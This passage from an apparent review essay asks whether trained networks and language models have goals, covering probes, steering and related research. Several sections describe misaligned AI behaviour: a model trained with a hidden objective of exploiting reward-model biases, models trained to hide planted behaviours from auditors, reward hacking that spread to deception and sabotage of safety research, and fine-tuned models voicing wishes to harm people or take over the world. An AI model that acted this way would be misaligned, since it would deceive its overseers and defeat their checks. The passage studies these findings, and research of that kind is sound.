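The third feature, the straight-line distance from the dividing square to the cheese, is the most surprising. A mouse that wanted to reach cheese quickly would care about how far it had to walk, and walls can make the walk long even when the cheese looks close. Mini and colleagues infer that visual closeness activates cheese-seeking, which is the kind of trigger shard theory predicts, but the evidence is thin. The straight-line and walking distances are strongly correlated, and dropping the straight-line distance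 lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. In 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, straight-line distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. Distance from the corner is a much safer finding, because its effect had the same sign in all 13 networks and dropping it lowers the accuracy to 75.9%.

### A map with the cheese marked on it

About halfway through, the network holds 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Each grid, called a channel, works as a rough map of the screen. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved too.

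To test whether the network uses this information, they replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the position of the cheese, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the dividing square 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place and 40% of the time when it was elsewhere. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

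The effect looks smaller when averaged over every square of a maze, partly because most squares offer only one sensible way forward. On average, the probabilities of the mouse's moves changed by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and by 1.26% with cheese in a random place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%, so the change was no larger when the cheese was in a random place.

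Mini and colleagues then changed a single activation. They set one number in channel 55 to 5.5, where real cheese usually produces about 0.6, and the mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It worked best near the route from the mouse's starting point to the top right corner, and less well further away. To measure success, they took the probability of each step along the direct route to the chosen square and calculated

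P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

If the mouse has a 90% chance of taking each correct step on a ten-step route, the route scores 0.9, although the mouse has only a 35% chance of completing it without a mistake. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 produced an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels produced 0.695. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the network probably tracks cheese in other ways.

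### Knowing where the cheese is and wanting it

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations and conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. The channels do track a target and affect whether the mouse goes there. Channel 55, for example, changes when the cheese moves. But a belief about the target's location could also do both. If someone moved the hospital on your map, you would drive to the wrong place, and if they erased it, you might not set out at all, even though you wanted to see a doctor as much as before.

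A simple formula separates the two:

pull towards place x = w × m(x)

Here m(x) is how strongly the network's map marks cheese at x, and w is how strongly marked cheese attracts the mouse. Suppose w is 2, the map marks the cheese with a 1, and the corner attracts the mouse with a strength of 1.5. The mouse goes to the cheese. We could send it to the corner by erasing the mark or by reducing w to 1, and its path might look the same either way. But a change in w should affect the mouse's behavior wherever the cheese is. Raising w should strengthen the mouse's attraction to cheese, and making w negative should drive the mouse away from cheese that the map still marks.

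Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments helps to tell these apart. They recorded the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracted those for the same maze without it to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the mouse moved around, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese, and in most of the mazes they show, it behaved as if the cheese had been removed. If the vector represented the strength of the attraction, adding it should have made the mouse seek the cheese more strongly, but it had no effect. An attraction already at full strength could explain that result, but not why a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. They conclude that subtracting the vector probably stops the network from detecting cheese at that location.

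They also built a vector for the corner by comparing each maze with a version in which a path reached further into the top right. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't weaken the attraction. Adding the vector may change the mouse's motivation, or it may only make the network register a path that isn't there.

The clearest results concern the map, and nobody has isolated w. Yet something in the second half of the network must turn a mark on the map into a route through a maze the network has never seen. The first half might fail to notice distant cheese, but editing the map bypasses that half. Artificial marks still lose their effect far from the mouse's usual route, so some of the dependence on context must arise in the second half. A shard theorist would say that the mouse is less attracted to marks far from its usual route. Alternatively, the network may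 be bad at finding routes to places where it never found cheese in training. Blocking the way to the corner would help to decide between these explanations, because a mouse that could find the route to the mark should then take it.

The network's attraction to cheese also can't change the way the rats' appetite for pellets did after pellets had made them ill. The network has no memory and receives only a picture of the maze, so nothing we could show it would make cheese less attractive. It can find new routes, but changing its goal would require retraining or editing it.

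### Agents with several targets

When a game has only one kind of target, it is hard to change what an agent pursues without also changing where it represents the target as being. A later experiment used Heist, a game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. The network used the same channels for all of these items, at different levels of activation.

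In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one item in each arm, the network went to the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time. Strongly negative activations mark places the network still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each item. Adding a constant may therefore make the start of the game resemble a later stage, when the network already has the blue key. That would again be closer to changing a belief, although it looks like a change of desire because none of the items had moved. The explanation is incomplete, because subtracting 5.8 sent the network to the red key about half the time, and nobody knows why.

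*can we change the goals of a toy rl agent*, an online post, describes a search for a rewritable goal in a network that plays Craftax, a survival game with many tasks. Probes could predict the network's likely goals from its activations, but probes given only the game's data did just as well. The situation usually makes the next useful action obvious, so the activation probes' success was no evidence that the network represented a goal. Attempts to steer the network with these probes also failed.

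Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter retrained copies of the network on single tasks, such as hunting cows, and copied a small set of the altered weights back into the original. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of the original network's 5 million weights was enough to make it as good at the task as the retrained copy. The experimenter interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, which resemble immature shards, and reports no shared place in the network where one could enter an arbitrary goal.

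### How researchers showed that a network plans

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small room. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. A network design called DRC learns to play well through reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how moves affect the board. It solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. This looks like planning, though perhaps a large set of heuristics could also benefit from extra time.

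Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They tested a DRC network in three steps.

They first trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for that square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had already computed most of the answer.

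Next, they drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board. Chains of arrows extended forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network started with an obvious but impossible route and replaced it with a longer one that worked. The arrows became more accurate when the experimenters held the player still for five steps. The claim that the network evaluates its plans is the least secure part of the argument, because the evidence for it comes mainly from selected examples.

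Finally, they edited the plans. In levels where a box could take a short or a long route, they changed the activations to encode "no box will leave this square" along the short route and, at the start of the long route, a push along it. When they edited the third layer, the network pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% when they used random vectors of similar size. A similar edit to the player's route worked in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% with random vectors.

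Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plans without probes. They found that 59 of a DRC network's 96 channels hold parts of plans. In a "right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They also worked out much of how the network builds a plan:

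1. The picture of the board starts short paths beside the boxes and targets.
2. Fixed patterns of weights extend each path by a square at a time, usually straight ahead.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another can form.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

After researchers made the weights that extend paths 40% stronger, a network trained on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level. This would be hard to explain if the network had only memorised local habits.

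### Does the Sokoban network have an objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that searches for options that score well on an explicit objective. Path strengths act somewhat like scores, since the network takes the stronger path. But they don't match the reward, which fell by 0.1 points with each step in training. Longer paths should therefore score lower, yet path strength doesn't reflect length at all. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

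The same research group had been more cautious a year earlier. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict box movements about 50 steps ahead, but found no sign that the network compared the values of whole plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in that sense. In the slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues refer to "sort of a value function", which seems about right, since a number that settles which way to push a box is much less than a ranking of outcomes.

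There is better evidence for a single goal. In the 2024 experiments, when Taufeeque and colleagues forced a bad plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed and followed a better one. It also tended to resist edits that would have left a box stuck. An agent that wanted to solve the level would do both. The researchers point out, however, that they edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the original plan may have survived and taken over again.

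### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, combines a neural network with a conventional search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them. In each puzzle, the player to move has only one winning move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again.

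They compared the network's activations on each puzzle with its activations on a slightly altered board, where the winning move was no longer so good. Then they copied activations from the altered board into the original calculation, one square at a time. In one of the later layers, replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land cut the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.5, enough to reduce a 50% chance to 13%. Doing the same for the most important unrelated square would reduce it only to about 37%. So the network uses information about a move that it can't make yet.

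Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of roughly 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect large enough to cut a 50% probability of the correct first move to 18% or less. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

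This shows look-ahead along the best line of play, which doesn't require the network to compare several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since found evidence that the network also considers alternative lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers favoured the correct move but its final output did not. Nearly nine in ten of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. Look-ahead was working normally, but later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away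 from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

Besides choosing moves, the network predicts who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, it predicted better chances after the correct move than after the one it chose. It had the plan and the evaluation it needed to play the correct move if its goal were simply to win, so a general habit of avoiding risk explains its choice better. Evidently, a network can look ahead and still sometimes choose a move out of habit.

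### Can a planner's goal be rewritten?

A planner may not need anything like a goal slot, even though its planning is directed at a goal. A satellite navigation system has one because drivers enter different addresses. A homing pigeon can find its way back from many unfamiliar places, although nobody can give it a new destination.

The Sokoban network is more like the pigeon. The experimenters could rewrite its plans for getting boxes to targets, but had much less success editing the nearest thing it has to a destination, the target it will fill next. A probe could partly predict this target, but editing the activations to encode a different one changed the network's behaviour accordingly only 4.6% of the time, compared with 49.3% for edits to the directions of boxes. The purpose of putting boxes on targets seems to lie in the weights that start paths at targets and extend them. We could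 probably get the network to treat a floor tile as a target by making it look like one, but that would change the network's input. To make it keep boxes away from targets, we would have to change the weights.

People built an objective into the complete Leela program. Its search uses the network's predictions of who will win, so a programmer who reversed those predictions would push the search towards losing moves. No one has found a similar way to redirect the network's own look-ahead towards losing moves.

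A network can therefore plan without having a goal that is easy to replace. This supports Belrose and Pope's doubts about goal slots, but it counts against using those doubts to dismiss goals altogether. The networks differ in which of the four posits they support:

| Network | Utility function that settles its choices | Single goal | Local goal representations | Any desire-like state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
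| CoinRun | No: the actor departs from the critic's values | Perhaps going right, judging by behaviour | Not tested | Uncertain |
| Maze | None found | No | Yes, but mainly a map of where the cheese is | Probably, though nobody has isolated the attraction |
| Craftax | None found | None found | None in activations, some goal-specific weights | Perhaps only reflexes |
| Sokoban | At most a partial one | Yes, within the game | Yes, as plans for particular boxes | Yes |
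| Chess, without the search program | No: it can reject the move it rates higher | Winning, with a competing habit | Future moves rather than goals | Probably |

The Sokoban network is the best case for realism. It had the same task in every level, so it needed no instructions. A language model gets a new task with almost every prompt, so it has a greater need for an internal state that holds the current goal and changes with the instructions.

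## Looking inside language models

Because a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, any state that holds its current goal should appear in its activations. Researchers can record all of these, but a large model computes thousands for every word. A single activation rarely has an obvious meaning, so most studies begin with probes.

### What a probe can establish

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results:

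score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose a model has only two activations. They are 3 and 1 when it processes the option of writing a poem, and 1 and 2 for filling in a tax form. If w₁ is 0.4, w₂ is −0.2 and b is 0, the poem scores 1 and the form scores 0. Training the probe adjusts w and b until the scores match a known property of each example, such as a utility fitted to the model's choices. If the probe then gives the right scores for new examples, the activations contain that information.

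A probe may find information that the model does not use. To understand a choice between a poem and a tax form, a model has to represent which task is which. A probe could predict the model's preference from the topic alone, even if nothing in the model represents the poem as better. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the difference between information and use.

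To test whether a model uses the combination of activations that a probe measures, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations. In the example, adding five times w, or (2, −1), to the tax form's activations makes them the same as the poem's. A real model has many more activations, and steering changes only the combination that the probe measures. If steering doesn't change the model's choices, the model probably wasn't using that combination to make them.

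### Utilities, maps and a useless key

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' forced choices, then trained linear probes to predict those utilities from a model's activations for each outcome. The probes were little better than chance with Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. With Llama 3.3 70B, they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

Mazeika and colleagues take this as direct evidence that large models represent utilities. But a larger model also represents more detail about every outcome, which gives a probe more information to use whether or not the model ranks the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test whether changing the probed states would change the choices. Any disorder in the choices also carries over to the probes, and Ajayi and colleagues found considerable disorder.

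In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to move one square at a time towards a goal in mazes laid out as text. Because they had put the goal in the prompt, they knew what the agent had been assigned to do. They then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason.

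The best probes, which were small neural networks, correctly identified roughly 70 to 76% of squares. On average, they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they were much worse at finding walls. A linear probe reached only 39% on mazes where the neural network probe reached 76%, but a more powerful probe is more likely to compute something that the model itself never computed.

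The decoded map helps explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the map. Some of these matches must be luck, since more than one move often brings the agent closer to the goal. But they suggest that the agent was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate representation of the layout. Overall, the real maze predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the map did, so the probes had missed some of the agent's information about the maze.

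Arghal and colleagues could also decode planned moves from the model's activations. A decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% using those from before. For longer plans, the earlier activations worked better, and the decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline, because a decoder using only the rough direction of the goal would easily beat it.

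To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced its activations with ones from a maze where the goal or the agent was in a different place. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either for the text of the maze or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the maze text is nearly the same as showing the agent a different maze, so the experiment doesn't identify a particular state that guides the moves. Even if it had identified one, a map with the goal marked on it is mainly a belief about where the goal is, like the maze network's map of the cheese.

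A behavioural test in the same study gives more evidence about what drives the agent's behaviour. When the agent had to fetch a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless, and the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Fewer than 3% of its moves without the door were wrong, but 75% of those wrong moves went towards the key. When the maze had two equally short routes and one contained a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs.

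Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. The behavior looks more like a heuristic triggered by seeing a key than a mistaken belief that the key might help, because the prompt explained what keys and doors do and the agent could see the whole maze. The heuristic was weak, since the agent still reached the goal in 99% of runs without a door.

### Changing a preference from inside

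In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) both read and changed models' preferences. They asked models to choose which of two tasks to complete, drawing the pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks that included maths problems, stories and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the probe's scores correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the new tasks were about a topic left out of the probe's training.

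The probe might only have been detecting the topic, so the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a network that summarises what a passage is about, and it did worse. They also changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When they added "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose along with the model's tendency to choose them.

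A prompt that gave Gemma a cruel character had a larger effect. Harmless responses had scored 4.5 points higher than harmful ones, but with this prompt the harmful ones scored 1.2 points higher. The text encoder's scores did not reverse. In the other model, Qwen 3.5 122B, the gap narrowed, but harmless responses still scored higher.

Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. A change equal to 6% of the activations' average size made Gemma choose the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%, while random directions of the same size had no effect.

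Steering comes closer to isolating a desire than the edits to the maze network's map did, because it changes how strongly the model favours each task while the task descriptions stay the same. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that steering might instead make one task more noticeable. One way to check would be to ask the model which task it wants to avoid. If steering only draws attention to a task, the model should name that task both when asked which it prefers and when asked which it wants to avoid.

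Berg and Kaiser's *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) used this check in a related experiment. They built a vector for valence (how good or bad a state is) from the difference between a model's activations for passages about states such as contentment and relief and its activations for passages about states such as distress and dread. The model wrote short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished text through the model again, adding the vector only during the passages about one zone, and stopped adding it before they asked the model to choose a zone. Since the text never changed, the vector could affect the choice only through the intermediate results that a language model stores for each word and uses later.

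Five of the seven models clearly leaned towards a zone after positive steering and away from it after negative steering. The effect reversed in all five when they were asked which zone to avoid, so the steering did more than make a zone noticeable. Gemma 3 27B was one of the two models that showed no clear effect, although Gilg and colleagues' vector controlled its choices almost completely. A direction for "good" may therefore differ from a direction for "preferred", though the results may also differ because the two experiments applied steering at different times.

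Berg and Kaiser traced the effect through OLMo 2 32B, whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. The effect was almost absent after pretraining and small after the model had learned to imitate example answers. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. The valence vector itself hardly changed. Apparently, pretraining had supplied a representation of good and bad, which corresponds to the mark m(x) in the maze formula, and preference training then connected it to choice, which corresponds to the attraction w.

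The steered state seems to attach to the zone rather than to the model's own experience of it. In the three models tested this way, steering passages about visits by someone called Maya changed the model's choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits. It also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. A belief that the zone is good, combined with a general tendency to choose good things, explains these results better than a memory of enjoying the zone does.

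OLMo could also remove steering that Berg and Kaiser had imposed. It removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 7% for steering in random directions and 4 to 5% for positive steering. It did not clearly seek out positive steering. Its removal of negative steering resembles an aversion, but the gloomy text it was writing was in its context, and it may only have been restoring its usual style.

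Value directions also differ in what they affect, and one can respond to what training rewarded without controlling choices between options. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction that tracks whether a model's own work is going well. Steering along it changes how confident the model sounds and how often it backtracks. Training 50 models to prefer a particular word made that word activate the direction most strongly in 36% of trials, up from 21%. But raising an option's value in the user's message did not make the models choose it more often.

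### Does one preference vector serve every character?

Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma prompts for six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and the cruel character. They had found the vector without any of these prompts, but it steered all six characters. On average, it moved the probability of choosing a task from about 5% to 95%. It could make the cruel character choose a helpful task, so it doesn't just strengthen obedience to the prompt.

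The probe's predictions carried over less well. The default assistant's probe predicted the cruel character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Using the assistant's own utilities as the prediction would have done worse, because their correlation with the cruel character's was −0.15.

On Qwen 3.5 122B, the probe predicted choices better than on Gemma, but steering did not control the choices. After Gilg and colleagues retrained Qwen to be a sadist, the original probe could no longer predict its preferences at all. They suggest that a smaller model may use a shared representation for different characters' preferences, while a larger one has room to represent them separately. Consistent with this, a probe did transfer to eleven versions of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, each retrained to have a different character.

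Even in Gemma, this falls short of a single utility function. Several orthogonal directions predict the model's choices, and Gilg and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the only one that matters. When they applied their vector to all of the text rather than to one task, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 65%, but the model also refused some ordinary work as beneath it. The vector seems to change a broad attitude towards whatever it is applied to, which a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome would not explain.

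### A planted objective

A method for finding a model's goals is hard to check when nobody knows what those goals are. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues addressed this by training a language model to have a hidden objective and asking teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate responses during training, by exploiting their biases. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams found it with the help of sparse autoencoders.

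A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of which are zero. Chalmers describes one with 34 million units, of which only about 100 are active at a time. Many units respond to a recognisable subject, such as Rwanda or the Golden Gate Bridge, so an auditor can see which subjects are active while a model writes its answer.

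In a replication with Llama 3.3 70B, Anthropic first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models. Based on tests of how the behaviour generalised, Anthropic concluded that the model had internalised the objective.

A goal and a collection of 52 habits would generalise differently. Suppose the model reads for the first time that reward models favour poems that mention rivers. If it wants high scores, this belief should be enough to make it add rivers to its poems, whereas a model with only 52 separate habits should write as before. Exploiting new biases in this way would therefore be evidence against separate habits, but it could come from one broad habit of behaving as documents say AI systems behave, rather than from a goal.

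The units that auditors find aren't enough to show which of these explanations is right. Chalmers points out that a "sycophancy" unit may be active whenever a model is sycophantic, although someone can be sycophantic without having the concept, let alone the goal. A model trained on documents about reward-model biases should have units for that subject even if it has no desire to exploit the biases. Better evidence of a single goal would be a state whose removal ended all 52 biases at once but left the model able to describe them. If each bias needed its own edit, "many learned biases" would be the better description. For now, the safest reading is that the model has a broad disposition that draws on many learned facts, which is a weaker claim than that it has an isolated goal state.

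Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to have one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines. They matched the models with each quirk so that they showed it about equally often, but the quirk was much easier to detect from activations in some models than in others. Building a quirk into a model's normal preference training often made it harder to detect than adding it afterwards. Training a model on the outputs of another model that had the quirk usually made it harder still.

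Searches for hidden behaviours in a model often fail even when there is something to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and trained the models not to confess to them. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs through ordinary conversation, and in 58% with a tool that produced many passages for the model to continue. No tool that used activations did as well, and sparse autoencoders helped little. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no goal of its own.

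### The network's desires or the character's?

When a chatbot can take on different characters, it is unclear what has the preferences. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, talking to a chatbot is roughly like talking to a character in a story that the network generates.

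There is evidence that the Assistant draws on what the network learned earlier. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) derives a direction by comparing a model's default activations with its activations when it plays other roles. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the default end, far from characters such as hermits and ghosts. *Story Imprinting* (2026) cites work in which emotion vectors taken from stories about human characters shifted the Assistant's preferences.

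These findings are weaker evidence that later training only selects. In OLMo, preference training seems to have added a link between valence and choice. A defender of the selection view could reply that the pretrained network already had the link but didn't treat the transcript as a story about someone making a choice.

A novelist can represent a thief's desire for a diamond, and use it to work out what the thief does next, without wanting the diamond herself. A network could likewise represent what the Assistant wants without wanting it. The preferences in Gilg and colleagues' experiments belong more naturally to the characters than to the network, because the preferences change with the prompt while the weights stay the same. Gilg and colleagues also argue that a being for which things can go well or badly seems to need broadly consistent preferences, and that personas are better candidates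 for such a being than whole models.

However, the machinery that acts on these preferences belongs to the network. In Gemma, one vector influences the choices of both the mathematician and the cruel character, while the prompt changes which tasks score highly. This is a little like a goal slot. Belrose and Pope's doubts about such slots are more convincing for a network with one task than for one that must imitate thousands of people with different desires. The poor transfer to the retrained sadist suggests that the machinery is only partly shared.

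If a single agent with its own goals lies behind all the characters, as some people suspect, one might expect probes trained on different characters to lean towards a common set of preferences. Gilg and colleagues found that each probe leaned towards the character whose choices they had used to train it, with no extra lean towards the Assistant's preferences. This is only modest evidence against a hidden agent, because an agent that rarely affected the choice of tasks would leave little trace in such probes. The online discussion of *the persona selection model* leaves open whether agency outside the character will emerge as developers use more reinforcement learning.

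The comparison with a novelist is also limited because a character with access to a computer can delete real files, whereas a thief in a novel can't steal anything. If the network's representations of what the character wants and believes combine to produce real actions, then the representation of what the character wants functions as a desire. Attributing that desire to the character, or to the network while it plays the character, leads to the same predictions.

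### What it would take to read a desire

Chalmers wants to identify beliefs and desires from a system's mechanisms, not just individual concepts. He calls this propositional interpretability because beliefs and desires are attitudes to propositions, which can be true or false. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, a model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even the full proposition isn't enough to identify the attitude, since a model that represents that a war has started may believe this or may be trying to bring it about.

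Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might contain the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. A model's written reasoning sometimes looks like such a log, but he warns that it can omit or misstate what produced the answer.

Desires are harder to label than beliefs. Researchers who trained probes on a network that plays the board game Othello could label each example because they knew where the black and white pieces were. Nobody has a comparable list of a language model's true goals. Gilg and colleagues used choices as labels instead, but choices depend on beliefs as well as desires. Objectives that researchers deliberately train into a model also provide labels, though that training may encode them in an unusual way.

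The labels would also have to separate attitudes to the same proposition. For example, researchers could record a coding agent's activations when it believes that its program passes every test, and again when it is trying to make the program pass. A probe that could tell these states apart on any topic would be detecting the attitude and not just the topic. Researchers could then change the state from a belief into a goal. Chalmers ties desire to action much as Stalnaker does, so after the change the agent should start repairing the program. If researchers also gave it a false belief about which file contained the error, it should edit the wrong file.

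Chalmers agrees with the Churchlands that the everyday concepts of belief and desire are crude, and he expects researchers to refine them into "generalized" attitudes that need not be mental. A thermostat set to 70 degrees has a goal in this sense, so an eliminativist could accept an entire thought log and still deny that it lists any desires.

But a log could also support eliminativism. If a desire led the agent to wander towards a useless key, the log should show either a goal of getting the key or a belief that the key would help. If careful tests found neither, and only a tendency to move towards the symbol for a key, then the agent didn't want the key in any sense that explains what it did.

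## Retraining experiments and real incidents

Reading a desire from a model's activations is slow and uncertain, but researchers can also look for motives in its behaviour, using the kind of retraining test that could reveal a single value scale. If one motive drives the model's behaviour in several settings, retraining it in one should also change what it does in the others, whereas if separate heuristics drive the behaviour, the change should stay local.

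Neither result would be conclusive. A change that spreads may have altered several habits at once, and a local change may only have added a habit that hides the motive, as when a shoplifter learns to avoid shops with cameras.

### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as answers expressing a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

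Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is a better measure of how far the change had spread.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes had this effect. In the second control, the model learned to write the same flawed code, but for an innocent reason. If training had changed only a coding habit, the reason shouldn't have mattered. Later results are less clear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication in which the educational version still produced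 more misbehaviour than the original model, and the paper's own ratings did not separate the two versions.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, made it misbehave more broadly than training it on insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Giving bad advice about car maintenance has little in common with wishing for world domination, unless both belong to a character that training has brought out.

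Other models are less susceptible to this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models with public weights on secure and insecure code, then had them complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became reliably more misaligned in each of two training runs. Three more did so in one run.

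Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code by the eighth of 40 steps, with no statistically significant change in its other answers until later, when the wider misbehaviour appeared. This counts against the idea that the model wrote bad code because it had come to want harm, since the harmful answers should then have appeared along with the code. The test could have missed a small early change, but the order suggests that the model first learned a habit, which further training then extended to other answers.

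The behavior that spread also differed from case to case. Some models became less truthful, some became more willing to express harmful aims, and only five of the 15 affected cases showed both. The models that behaved best before fine-tuning tended to worsen more. That would make sense if fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training, but that alone can't explain why insecure code did more damage than secure code.

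### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking means earning reward by cheating, such as altering the tests a program is supposed to pass. Taylor and colleagues trained models to cheat on harmless tasks, including writing poetry, and some of the models then wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

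According to *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, an online post, Anthropic prevented much of this spread with a small change to how the training prompts presented the cheating. The post argues that a model infers from its own training what role it is playing. A model that cheats against the rules is playing a cheat, but cheating that the prompt allows implies nothing about the model's character. This resembles the control with educational code. It also suggests that the spread depends on something more like a motive than a particular act, since the acts stayed the same.

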